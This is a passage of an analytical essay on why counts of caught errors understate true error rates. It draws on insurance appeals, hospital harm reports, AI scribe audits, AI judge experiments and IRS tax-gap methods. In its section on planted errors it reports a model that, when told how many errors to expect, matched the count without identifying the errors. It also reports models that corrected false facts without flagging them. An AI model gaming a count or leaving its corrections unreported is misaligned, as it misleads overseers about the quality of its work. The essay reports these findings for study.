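The appeal figures can't show how many of the roughly 3.6 million unappealed denials were wrong, so they don't give an overall error rate. A patients' group could claim that insurers get four denials in five wrong, but only by assuming that the unappealed denials resemble the appealed ones. An insurer could reply that more than 99 per cent of its decisions stand, which counts every unappealed denial as correct.

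An overturned denial isn't always an error either. KFF points out that the original request may have lacked the documents needed to justify the treatment. The figures also don't separate decisions that software helped make from other decisions.

Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. Patients appealed 7.5 per cent of denials in 2019 and 11.5 per cent in 2024, while the overturn rate stayed above 80 per cent throughout, so the share of all denials that insurers reversed must have risen by roughly half. Insurers may have made more mistakes, or patients may have become more willing to appeal.

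Comparing insurers doesn't help much. Kaiser Foundation Health Plan reversed 51 per cent of appealed denials, the lowest rate of any insurer, but only 1.6 per cent of its denials were appealed. It therefore reversed about 0.8 per cent of all its denials, less than a tenth of the overall figure. Kaiser's denials may be sounder, but Kaiser also runs its own hospitals and works with an affiliated group of doctors, who may settle disagreements without an appeal.

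Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, requires advance approval for far fewer services. Its figures for 2022 show how the choice of denominator can reverse a ranking:

| Service | Denials appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Denials overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical equipment | 1.5% | 63.9% | 1.0% |
| Ambulance transport | 19.6% | 26.3% | 5.2% |
| Hospital outpatient care | 6.6% | 22.2% | 1.5% |

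Denials of medical equipment look the worst by overturn rate, the share of appeals that succeed, but the best by the share of all denials overturned. Perhaps people appeal these denials only when they have an exceptionally strong case. If more people appealed, the overturn rate would probably fall, even though the original decisions would be no better.

### The reversal rates in Mathews v. Eldridge

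The US Supreme Court considered this problem in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), when it decided whether the government must hold a hearing before it stops someone's disability benefits. Justice Powell wrote that the answer depends partly on the risk that the existing procedure will wrongly end the benefits, and on how much an extra safeguard would help. A high reversal rate seemed to be good evidence of such a risk.

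A recipient who lost her benefits could first ask the state agency to reconsider, and then ask for a hearing before a judge. In a footnote, which the legal site FindLaw reproduces, the Court objected that outside groups had overstated the relevant reversal rate by looking only at the reconsidered decisions that people appealed. The effect is easy to see with invented numbers. Suppose the government stops 1,000 people's benefits:

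- 200 people ask for reconsideration, and 60 of them win
- 50 of the other 140 go on to a hearing, and 30 of them win

The reversal rate is 60 per cent of hearings, 45 per cent of people who challenged the decision, or 9 per cent of everyone who lost benefits. The relevant figure for what a hearing adds to reconsideration may be 30 people out of 1,000, or 3 per cent.

The Court had a reason to prefer a large denominator, since Justice Powell wrote that procedural rules should reflect the risk of error in "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions", and people who appeal twice are unlikely to be typical. But dividing by all 1,000 people again assumes that the 800 who did nothing received correct decisions. Some of them may have had no way to tell whether their decisions were correct. Recipients at the time could not read the medical reports in their own files themselves, though a representative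 could.

Both the recipient and the agency could also add evidence at reconsideration, so here too a reversal didn't prove an earlier mistake.

Eldridge's case shows how the statistics can miss a dispute. He disputed one of the agency's statements about his medical condition in writing, and the agency stopped his benefits anyway. He then went to court without asking for reconsideration, so at that point neither stage would have counted him as a reversal. Two lower courts ruled that he was entitled to a hearing first, and the Supreme Court overruled them. It was reviewing the procedure, not whether the agency had been right about his health.

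### Incident reports and patients' records

Hospitals make it possible to compare a count of caught errors with something closer to the real total. Staff are supposed to report incidents that harm patients. The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) has also checked a sample of patient records for harm, whether or not anyone reported it. Its 2022 study, *Adverse Events in Hospitals*, found that a quarter of hospitalised Medicare patients came to harm in October 2018.

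The inspectors then checked whether the hospitals knew about the events. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, published in July 2025, reports that hospitals had missed about half of them in both their incident reports and their other monitoring systems. Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events* puts the figure at 49 per cent of the 299 events the inspectors traced among 770 patients.

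Hospital staff had the patients' charts, so they had the comparator that a refused applicant often lacks. In many of the missed cases, they did not consider the event harm or said that recording it was not standard practice, often because the hospital defined harm narrowly. An office similarly undercounts its errors when it corrects a claimant's award but logs the correction as a response to new evidence.

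The inspector general's earlier reports show how misleading a trend in such a count can be. According to Becker's Hospital Review, hospitals were missing 86 per cent of harm events in 2012, so they picked up 14 of every 100, compared with 51 in the later report. Yet the share of patients who came to harm hardly changed, from just over a quarter in the 2010 report to a quarter in October 2018. A manager who watched only the recorded events would have seen them more than triple and might have concluded that the hospital was becoming dangerous. The comparison is rough, because the two reports may have defined a recorded event differently, but a change in recording practice could clearly affect the count far more than any change in care.

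The number shrinks again when institutions report to regulators. Hospitals must report certain harms to the federal Medicare agency and to state governments, but HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* found that they reported few of the events they had captured. Nursing homes failed to report 43 per cent of the falls that put their Medicare residents in hospital with major injuries, according to HHS OIG's *Adverse Events*, a list of the office's work. A national regulator that compares institutions by the reports it receives may mostly be comparing how willing they are to report.

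Harm is an imperfect measure of error, because only 43 per cent of the harm in the 2022 study was preventable and some mistakes harm nobody. The records can also be incomplete, so the inspectors' figure is only an estimate of the total, though a better one.

### The same notes, different reviewers

An institution that reviews its own decisions doesn't have to depend on complaints, but the number of errors it finds depends on who reviews the decisions and how. The clearest evidence comes from medical notes written by AI scribes. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) describes a preprint by Bergman and colleagues, from a company that makes such a scribe. The preprint compares one product's notes with clinicians' notes from 385 consultations. Clinicians working unaided found errors in 6.2 per cent of the AI notes, and a calibrated automated reviewer found errors in 24.4 per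 cent.

The AI notes were the same, so the fourfold difference comes entirely from the review. The clinicians may have missed errors, or the software may have flagged harmless wording. If a department switched from human to automated review while also changing its drafting tool, it could easily blame the new tool for the rise in caught errors.

Fox and colleagues measured how much the instructions to a reviewer matter. They took 1,295 possible errors in 115 notes by three commercial scribes and asked a language model to judge each one. The strict instruction was to reject a possible error if there was any defensible case for doing so. The lenient instruction was to accept it if a reasonable reviewer would want it corrected before the note was filed, even if it was minor or arguable.

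| Reviewer and instruction | Possible errors accepted | Notes with at least one error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5, strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

Changing one paragraph of instructions could therefore change an office's reported share of AI drafts with errors from a quarter to nearly all, and neither figure is correct. Two clinicians who did not know the earlier verdicts reviewed 13 important items that the strict reviewers had rejected, and judged all 13 to be real failures. This suggests the strict figure is too low, though 13 items are too few to say by how much.

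A strict standard also changes the mix of errors on record. In the full study of 565 notes, a strict panel of models accepted 32.2 per cent of the alleged wrong doses and measurements and 24.6 per cent of the alleged fabrications, but only 6.1 per cent of the alleged omissions. The reviewers could settle a dispute about a dose by checking the transcript, whereas an omission required a judgement about what the note should have contained. Some of the alleged omissions were probably weak claims. But a senior caseworker or judge who upholds only clear-cut challenges may well have a similar effect, so that even the hidden errors people notice go unrecorded.

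This may explain some disagreements between studies. Omissions made up more than half of all errors in the earlier audits of AI scribes, but only 23.1 per cent in this one. When another team instead counted the share of notes with an omission, as Fox and colleagues did, the two results were close, at 18 and 15.4 per cent.

Treating a professional's version as the correct answer doesn't solve the problem. In their other paper, on omissions, Fox and colleagues checked 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections against the transcripts. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, and the two collections averaged 10.7 and 7.1 per note. Treating these notes as correct would mean counting many of the clinicians' mistakes as software errors.

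It is more useful to review human and AI drafts in the same way and compare the results. Fox and colleagues cite another company's study, by Palm and colleagues, which found made-up content in 31 per cent of the company's AI notes and 20 per cent of doctors' notes on the same visits. The reviewers may have been too strict, since they faulted a fifth of the doctors' notes, but they applied the same test to both. The comparison is still fair only if reviewers are as good at finding the errors software tends to make as the errors people tend to make. For example, an automated reviewer that is bad at detecting omissions will miss more errors from whichever drafter omits more.

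### Corrections that leave no record

Officials correct some errors before anyone outside the institution can see them. For example, an official who spots a wrong date in a draft will probably just fix it. The claimant benefits, but unless the institution saves the draft, the error is missing from every count.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?*, tested something similar with eight language models in the role of a judge. They took 120 US Supreme Court cases and planted one false procedural fact, such as the wrong result in the lower court, in one side's arguments. The record that the model received was correct, so it could check. The models wrote 3,832 rulings:

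| What the ruling did with the planted error | Rulings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated it as fact | 111 | 2.9% |
| Named it and rejected it | 634 | 16.5% |
| Gave the true fact without mentioning the error | 2,988 | 78.0% |
| Did not address the point | 99 | 2.6% |

The rulings gave the true fact in 3,622 cases, but someone searching them for corrections would find only 634, because the rest don't mention the lawyers' mistake.

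The number of visible corrections also varied with the prompt. When the researchers gave the models a short list of a judge's duties, the share of rulings that named the error rose from 9 to 25 per cent, while the share that repeated it stayed at about 3 per cent. A court counting its corrections would have recorded nearly three times as many, even though no fewer errors got into its rulings. The number of corrections also varied by model. Without the list, Claude Opus 5 named the error in 53 per cent of its rulings and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 per cent, but both almost never repeated it.

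"Silent correction" may overstate what the models did. They were instructed to set out the procedural history, so they could copy the right fact from the record without noticing that a lawyer had got it wrong. They may also have remembered some of the cases from training. Another language model sorted the rulings into the four groups, and three human annotators didn't always agree with it or with one another. In a sample that included 15 rulings the sorting model had marked as repeating the error, most annotators agreed with that label for only five. The exact shares are therefore uncertain, but the models clearly dropped most of the planted errors without comment.

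When officials correct a tool's errors without recording them, the office can't see how much it depends on those corrections. Suppose a tool puts a wrong figure in 300 drafts a year. Officials fix 250 and the other 50 reach claimants. If 20 per cent of those are caught, the office records 10 errors, and the tool looks excellent. If officials come to trust the tool and fix only 150, the office will record 30 errors, and its managers may suspect that an update has damaged the software, even though it hasn't changed. Comparing saved first drafts with the letters sent, as California's law on police reports would make possible, would show that officials were correcting fewer errors.

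### Invented sources as a warning sign

The best defence of the count is that visible errors are signs of hidden ones, even though the count misses most of those. An official who had tried to open the cited sources would have noticed that one of them didn't exist. If she didn't check the sources, she may not have read the file either, so the same letter is more likely to omit a document or misread a rule. The Quebec arbitration fits this argument, since the arbitrator who cited invented authorities had also handed over much of his task.

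Some invented numbers show how strong the signal could be. Suppose officials review 20 per cent of drafts carelessly and the rest carefully:

| | Careless review | Careful review |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all decisions | 20% | 80% |
| Chance of an invented source | 10% | 1% |
| Chance of a hidden error | 40% | 10% |

Out of 1,000 decisions, 28 contain an invented source, and 20 of those had a careless review. The chance of a hidden error is about 31 per cent in these 28 decisions and 16 per cent in the others. A reviewer with limited time should therefore start with the decisions that contain an invented source, and read the whole file rather than just delete the citation.

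But an office can have fewer invented sources without having fewer hidden errors. Suppose it installs a citation checker that removes nine out of ten invented sources and changes nothing else. The number of decisions with an invented source falls from 28 to about 3, but the officials are as careless as before and about 160 decisions still contain a hidden error. The remaining invented sources are still a good reason to open those files, but the drop in their number is no longer evidence that the office reviews its drafts more carefully.

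The experiments by Xie and colleagues offer some evidence on whether the two kinds of error go together, because the same models did two other tasks. In one, they wrote a parliamentary committee's report from witnesses' evidence, and the researchers counted how often a report cited a finding but dropped both limitations the witness had attached, such as a small sample. A reader of the report couldn't see this omission. In the other, the models decided whether a conference should accept a research paper. Three vague reviews argued against the paper's real outcome and one detailed review argued for it, so siding with the three may indicate misweighting. The table gives the results without the list of duties.

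| Model | Repeated the planted error | Dropped both limitations | Followed the vague majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 34% | 51% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1% | 44% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2% | 20% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 2% | 48% | 38% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 3% | 45% | 50% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 4% | 60% | 66% |
| GLM-5.3 | 5% | 57% | 71% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 7% | 65% | 43% |

The three models that most often repeated the planted error also dropped the most limitations. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones, the rankings in the first two columns agree at about 0.8, and those in the first and third agree at only about 0.2. The agreement between the first two columns supports the defence for omissions, but there are only eight models, several from the same developer, and they differ by only a few percentage points in the first column. Siding with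 a majority is also not always a mistake.

The effect of the prompt is evidence against the defence. When the prompt listed the duties of each role, the share of citations that omitted both limitations fell from 47 to 33 per cent, and the share of decisions that followed the vague majority fell from 48 to 28 per cent. The share of rulings that repeated the planted error did not change. Anyone who judged the models by that checkable error would have missed the large improvement in the other two measures. GPT-4.1's work on the Polish exam showed a similar split between clerical details and legal reasoning.

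None of this shows whether visible and hidden errors occur in the same real decisions. To find out, an institution could use software to search its letters for invented sources and wrong sums, then have experienced officials read the full files for random samples of letters with and without such errors. Someone would have to correct the visible errors first, because a reviewer who sees an invented source will look harder for other faults. If the true rates of hidden error were 31 and 16 per cent, as in the example, about 125 letters of each kind would usually be enough to detect the difference. If 28 letters in 1,000 had a visible error, the software would have to search about 4,500 letters to find 125 of them.

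A clear difference would justify using visible errors to choose which files to open. To justify using their number as a measure of quality, the institution would also have to show that visible and hidden errors rise and fall together over time. It could give randomly chosen officials more time for each draft and see whether both kinds become rarer. It could also repeat the full review before and after installing a citation checker. If invented sources disappeared but hidden errors remained as common as before, the count would look better but would no longer be a useful warning of hidden errors.

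## Estimating the errors that nobody caught

An institution that knew the catch probability for one kind of error could estimate how many it made by dividing the number caught by that probability. If an office has 20 wrong sums on record and people catch one in five, it made about 100. But the catch probability is hard to measure without already knowing about the errors nobody caught. There are three ways to estimate it, and each relies on an assumption that is least likely to hold for hidden errors.

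### Planting known errors

In the 1970s, software developers tested their testers by adding known bugs to a program and counting how many they found. If a tester missed a third of the known bugs, he had probably missed about a third of the real ones. An office could do the same with its decisions:

1. Write mock case files, each with a decision letter, and plant known errors in some of the letters.
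2. Give them to people like the affected parties, such as former claimants, without saying how many errors there are.
3. For each kind of error, work out what share of the planted errors the readers found.
4. Divide the number of real errors of that kind that people noticed by that share.

The office should never plant errors in real letters, because a claimant could lose money or give up a good case before anyone told her the truth.

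Suppose the office plants 20 invented sources and 20 omissions, and the readers find 16 of the first and 3 of the second. It also asks everyone who received a real letter that year what mistakes they noticed. After checking the answers, it confirms 32 invented sources and 6 omissions. The estimates are:

- invented sources: 32 ÷ (16 ÷ 20) = 40
- omissions: 6 ÷ (3 ÷ 20) = 40

The two estimates are the same, but the one for omissions is much less certain. Readers who find 3 of 20 planted omissions could have a true detection rate anywhere from about 5 to 36 per cent, so the six real omissions they caught could be part of a total of about 17 to 115. The range for invented sources is only about 35 to 55. If the office planted 200 omissions and readers found 30, the range for omissions would narrow to about 29 to 56.

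An office that uses its complaint records instead of a survey also has to allow for the steps between noticing an error and recording a correction. If only three in ten noticed errors lead to a recorded correction, it will have about 10 invented sources and 2 omissions on record. Dividing those 10 by 80 per cent, the share of invented sources that readers notice, would give an estimate of about 13, a third of the real number.

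The method assumes that people find planted errors as often as real ones. Volunteers in a test expect mistakes and read closely, while a claimant may be ill or upset. Planted errors also tend to be the kind a reader can find. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) describes planting errors in research manuscripts, for example by changing a 2.25-fold increase in speed to 2.5-fold in one place and leaving the correct figure in another. A careful reader can find that contradiction without any other document, but a letter that omits an exemption may not contain one. Both problems make readers seem better at finding errors than they are, so the office will underestimate how many errors it made. The office also can't plant a kind of error it doesn't know about.

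Planted errors can test a software checker as well. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model* (2025), researchers altered a table of information taken from published studies and asked a model to check it against those studies. The model flagged one of ten wrong dates. It missed all 40 cells where the researchers had swapped entries between columns or rows, and cited page numbers as evidence that the swapped entries were correct.

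The number of planted errors must stay secret. *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026) compares how models proofread with and without being told how many errors to expect. When GPT-5.4 was told the number, its score for reporting the right number of errors rose from 0.58 to 0.99, but its score for identifying the actual errors stayed at 0.20. An office that only counted the flags would have thought the model almost perfect. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did get better at identifying the errors, from 0.28 to 0.51, but this was still far below its near-perfect score for the count.

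### Comparing two channels

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back and later catching a second batch. If a tenth of the second batch has marks, the first batch was probably about a tenth of all the fish. This method is called capture–recapture, and an office can use it if it learns of errors through two separate channels. One might be complaints. The other might be a program that checks every letter for mistakes but doesn't see the case file. The formula is:

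estimated errors = (errors found by the first channel × errors found by the second) ÷ errors found by both

The channels must be independent, meaning that an error found by one is no more or less likely to be found by the other. Suppose there are 100 errors and each channel finds 40. If the channels are independent, they should have about 16 errors in common, and the formula gives 40 × 40 ÷ 16 = 100. Suppose instead that the second channel is a charity that helps its clients complain. Many of the errors it finds will also arrive as complaints, so the overlap might be 32, and the estimate falls to 50. If the charity instead helps only people who have decided not to complain, the overlap will be too small and the estimate too high.

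Even two channels that never influence each other can give a badly wrong answer if some errors are much easier to catch than others. In this invented example, an office makes 70 easy errors and 400 hidden ones:

| | True number | Found by complaints | Found by the program | Found by both | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy errors | 70 | 56 | 35 | 28 | 70 |
| Hidden errors | 400 | 4 | 4 | 0 | None |
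| All errors together | 470 | 60 | 39 | 28 | 84 |

Together, the two channels find 71 different errors. An estimate of 84 total errors implies that they missed only 13, but they actually missed 399. The errors that both channels found are all easy ones, so the pooled estimate provides almost no information about the hidden errors.

The office therefore has to estimate each kind of error separately. The formula gives the true number of easy errors, but for hidden errors it requires dividing by zero. A standard adjustment avoids this by adding one to each of the three numbers and subtracting one from the result, but it estimates just 24 hidden errors.

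No adjustment can solve this problem, because there are too few matches. Each channel catches one hidden error in 100, so both will catch the same one only once in 10,000. At 400 hidden errors a year, the office would wait 25 years on average for a single match. If that match came in a year when each channel found four hidden errors, the formula would put the total at 16 instead of 400.

Separating errors by kind also helps only if the errors within each kind are about equally easy to catch. Omissions range from a medical report that the claimant remembers sending to an exemption she has never heard of. An estimate for omissions will mostly reflect the ones people can notice, so the office should treat it as a minimum.

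### Modelling the reviewer as well as the error

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has a similar problem, because its examiners don't find all the income that people fail to report. In a 1976 study, examiners audited tax returns without seeing the reports that third parties such as employers and banks send to the IRS, which then compared the audit results with those reports. For every dollar of unreported income that the examiners had found, the reports revealed another $2.28 that they had missed, according to *Estimation of the Underreporting Tax Gap for Tax Years 2014–2016* (Risler, Fieman and colleagues, 2022). To account for missed income, the IRS began multiplying the amounts that examiners found without such reports, typically by 3.28.

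That study relied on third-party reports for comparison, and these don't exist for much of the income people hide. The economist Jonathan Feinstein developed a method, detection-controlled estimation, that uses differences between examiners instead. Suppose two reviewers each check 200 decisions picked at random. Reviewer A finds errors in 30 and reviewer B in 15. The two sets should contain about the same number of errors, so B probably misses at least half of them. If A finds every error, the true error rate is 15 per cent.

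Feinstein (1991), in *An Econometric Analysis of Income Tax Evasion and Its Detection*, uses two equations. The first predicts how much income a taxpayer hides, from facts such as her income, her tax rate and whether she owns a business. The second predicts what share of it the examiner finds, from the complexity of the return and who the examiner is. The audit data contain only the product of the two:

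income found = income hidden × share found

Feinstein estimated both equations together from IRS audits for 1982 and 1985. In each year, he allowed for the individual ability of 43 examiners who each handled at least 15 of the returns. He found that the average examiner detected about half of the hidden income. To estimate the total, he multiplied the detected amount by 1.94 for 1982 and 1.96 for 1985, though the true multiplier could plausibly be between about 1.6 and 2.4.

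The IRS now applies a later version of the method to a random sample of tax returns. For 2014 to 2016, its examiners' findings implied that individuals underreported their income tax by $145 billion a year. Correcting for what examiners missed raised this to $278 billion. Risler and colleagues show that the size of the correction varies with the kind of income. The correction multiplied the estimate for capital gains by 4.5, for sole traders' income by 2.3, and for unemployment benefits by only 1.2. An office would likewise need a separate correction for each kind of error.

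For AI-drafted decisions, the first equation could use the type of case, the length of the file and the drafting tool. The second could use the reviewer's identity, experience and time spent on the file.

The comparison shows how good reviewers are relative to one another, but it is much weaker evidence of how good each one is. Reviewer A may have found only three quarters of the errors, in which case the true error rate is 20 per cent and B found 37.5 per cent of the errors. Their counts would still be 30 and 15. Feinstein shows that in one version of his model, many errors with poor detection fit the data as well as few errors with good detection. Other versions can separate the two, but only because they assume a particular statistical form for each equation. His estimate of the share of hidden income that the best examiners found ranged from about 75 to over 90 per cent, depending on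 the version.

His model gave a slightly lower detection rate for false deductions than for hidden income, which is hard to believe because deductions leave a paper trail and should be easier for examiners to detect. His totals have some support, though. He estimated that the government lost $47 billion in 1982 through false returns by individuals, close to the IRS's own figure of $46.2 billion, which relied mainly on the 1976 study.

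The estimate will also be too low if every examiner misses the same kind of error. The IRS in effect compares its examiners with a hypothetical "best" one, according to *Tax Gap*, a 2024 review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress. If even the best examiner can't detect a particular scheme, the correction leaves it out. For example, *Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution* (Guyton, Langetieg and colleagues, 2025) examined people who admitted during enforcement campaigns between 2009 and 2012 that they had hidden money abroad, and found that random audits had rarely detected such evasion even when it was happening. Similarly, if none of an office's reviewers knows that carers are exempt from a sanction, they will all approve letters that ignore the exemption, and comparing the reviewers won't reveal the error.

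False alarms cause the opposite problem. Feinstein assumes that examiners never find evasion where there is none. But the IRS data include findings that are later reversed on appeal, and the Tax Policy Center's *The Tax Gap's Many Shades of Gray* warns that the method may magnify these false findings. A reviewer who wrongly faults many good decisions will look like the best in the office, and the model will count her extra findings as errors that her colleagues missed. IRS officials told GAO that they don't know whether their estimates of undetected income are too high or too low.

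### Deciding the same file again

IRS officials told GAO that the agency cannot audit the same taxpayer twice, so it can't easily check its estimates in the field. But a benefits office can use blind re-decision, in which a second official decides the same file from the original documents, without seeing the first decision or any AI summary, and a third official examines any differences. The office should pick the files at random from all its decisions, including grants and refusals that nobody challenged. Of the sources of evidence described here, only this kind of random review can reveal errors that no complaint would, and detection-controlled estimation also depends on it. It is more thorough than the Home Office's check of 203 interview summaries, which didn't cover the decisions based on them. But reviewers miss errors too. When two groups of IRS examiners separately screened the same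 returns from people with incomes above $30 million, they generally picked out different issues. An office should therefore give its reviewers some mock files with planted errors, and expect the error rate they report to be too low unless they also raise many false alarms.

### What to publish beside the count

An institution that publishes its caught-error count could add three things: the errors broken down by kind, the estimated catch probability for each kind, and the share of decisions it examined without a complaint. Suppose the office that planted errors issued 2,000 decisions in the year and had 200 of them, picked at random, decided again. In 12 of the 200, the second and third officials agreed that the first had given evidence the wrong weight. It could publish this table:

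| Kind of error | Recorded after a complaint | Estimated catch probability | Estimated total (likely range) | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented sources | 10 | 24% | 40 (35–55) | Planted errors |
| Omissions | 2 | 5% | 40 (17–115) | Planted errors |
| Wrong weight | 0 | Close to 0 | 120 (70–200) | Blind re-decision |

The catch probabilities in the first two rows combine the readers' success rates with the share of noticed errors that lead to a recorded correction, which is three in ten. Someone who saw only the count would know of 12 errors out of an estimated 200 and would think that invented sources were the main problem. The office can also check the estimate against the tenth of the files that officials decided again. If there were 40 omissions, those officials should have found about four.

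An office that checks more decisions will probably find more errors, so its other figures should be read alongside the share of decisions it examined. The office should also say how it chose the files. Checking the riskiest files finds more errors for the same effort, but the error rate among them can't be applied to the rest. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) ranks AI translations of ancient Pali texts by risk and estimates that reviewing the riskiest fifth would cover 40 per cent of the major errors, as judged by a panel of language models.

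*Auditing the Judge* (2026) gives a formula for the error rate among the items that nobody reviews:

remaining error rate = overall error rate × (1 − share of errors in the reviewed items) ÷ (1 − share of items reviewed)

If 10 per cent of all decisions contain an error and the office's risk ranking works as well as the one for the translations, the riskiest fifth of decisions will contain 40 per cent of the errors. If the office reviews only that fifth, the error rate in the unreviewed four fifths will be 10% × 0.6 ÷ 0.8 = 7.5 per cent, only slightly better than the average. The office still needs a random sample to find the overall error rate.

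Publishing an estimate as a range discourages readers from trusting it too much. GAO's *Tax Fraud* (2026) estimates that the US government loses between $116 billion and $304 billion a year to tax fraud, and lists its key assumptions. An office could likewise state that its estimate of omissions assumes people find real omissions as often as planted ones.

An institution can also stop publishing its estimates when they become inconvenient, or fall behind. The IRS was due to update its estimates of unpaid tax in autumn 2025. In *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts*, Johnson reports that the agency's chief executive has questioned how useful the estimates are and is reviewing the data and methods. Johnson, who set up the research programme the IRS still uses, accepts that a review may be justified but argues that it shouldn't delay the update, which would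 provide a baseline for judging recent changes to tax law and staffing. EconoTimes' *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Update Leaves $606 Billion Estimate as Latest* reports that the figure for 2022 was still the latest in mid-November 2026. An office that plans to replace its drafting tool needs the same kind of baseline, so it should make its first estimates before the new tool arrives and commit to a date for the next ones.
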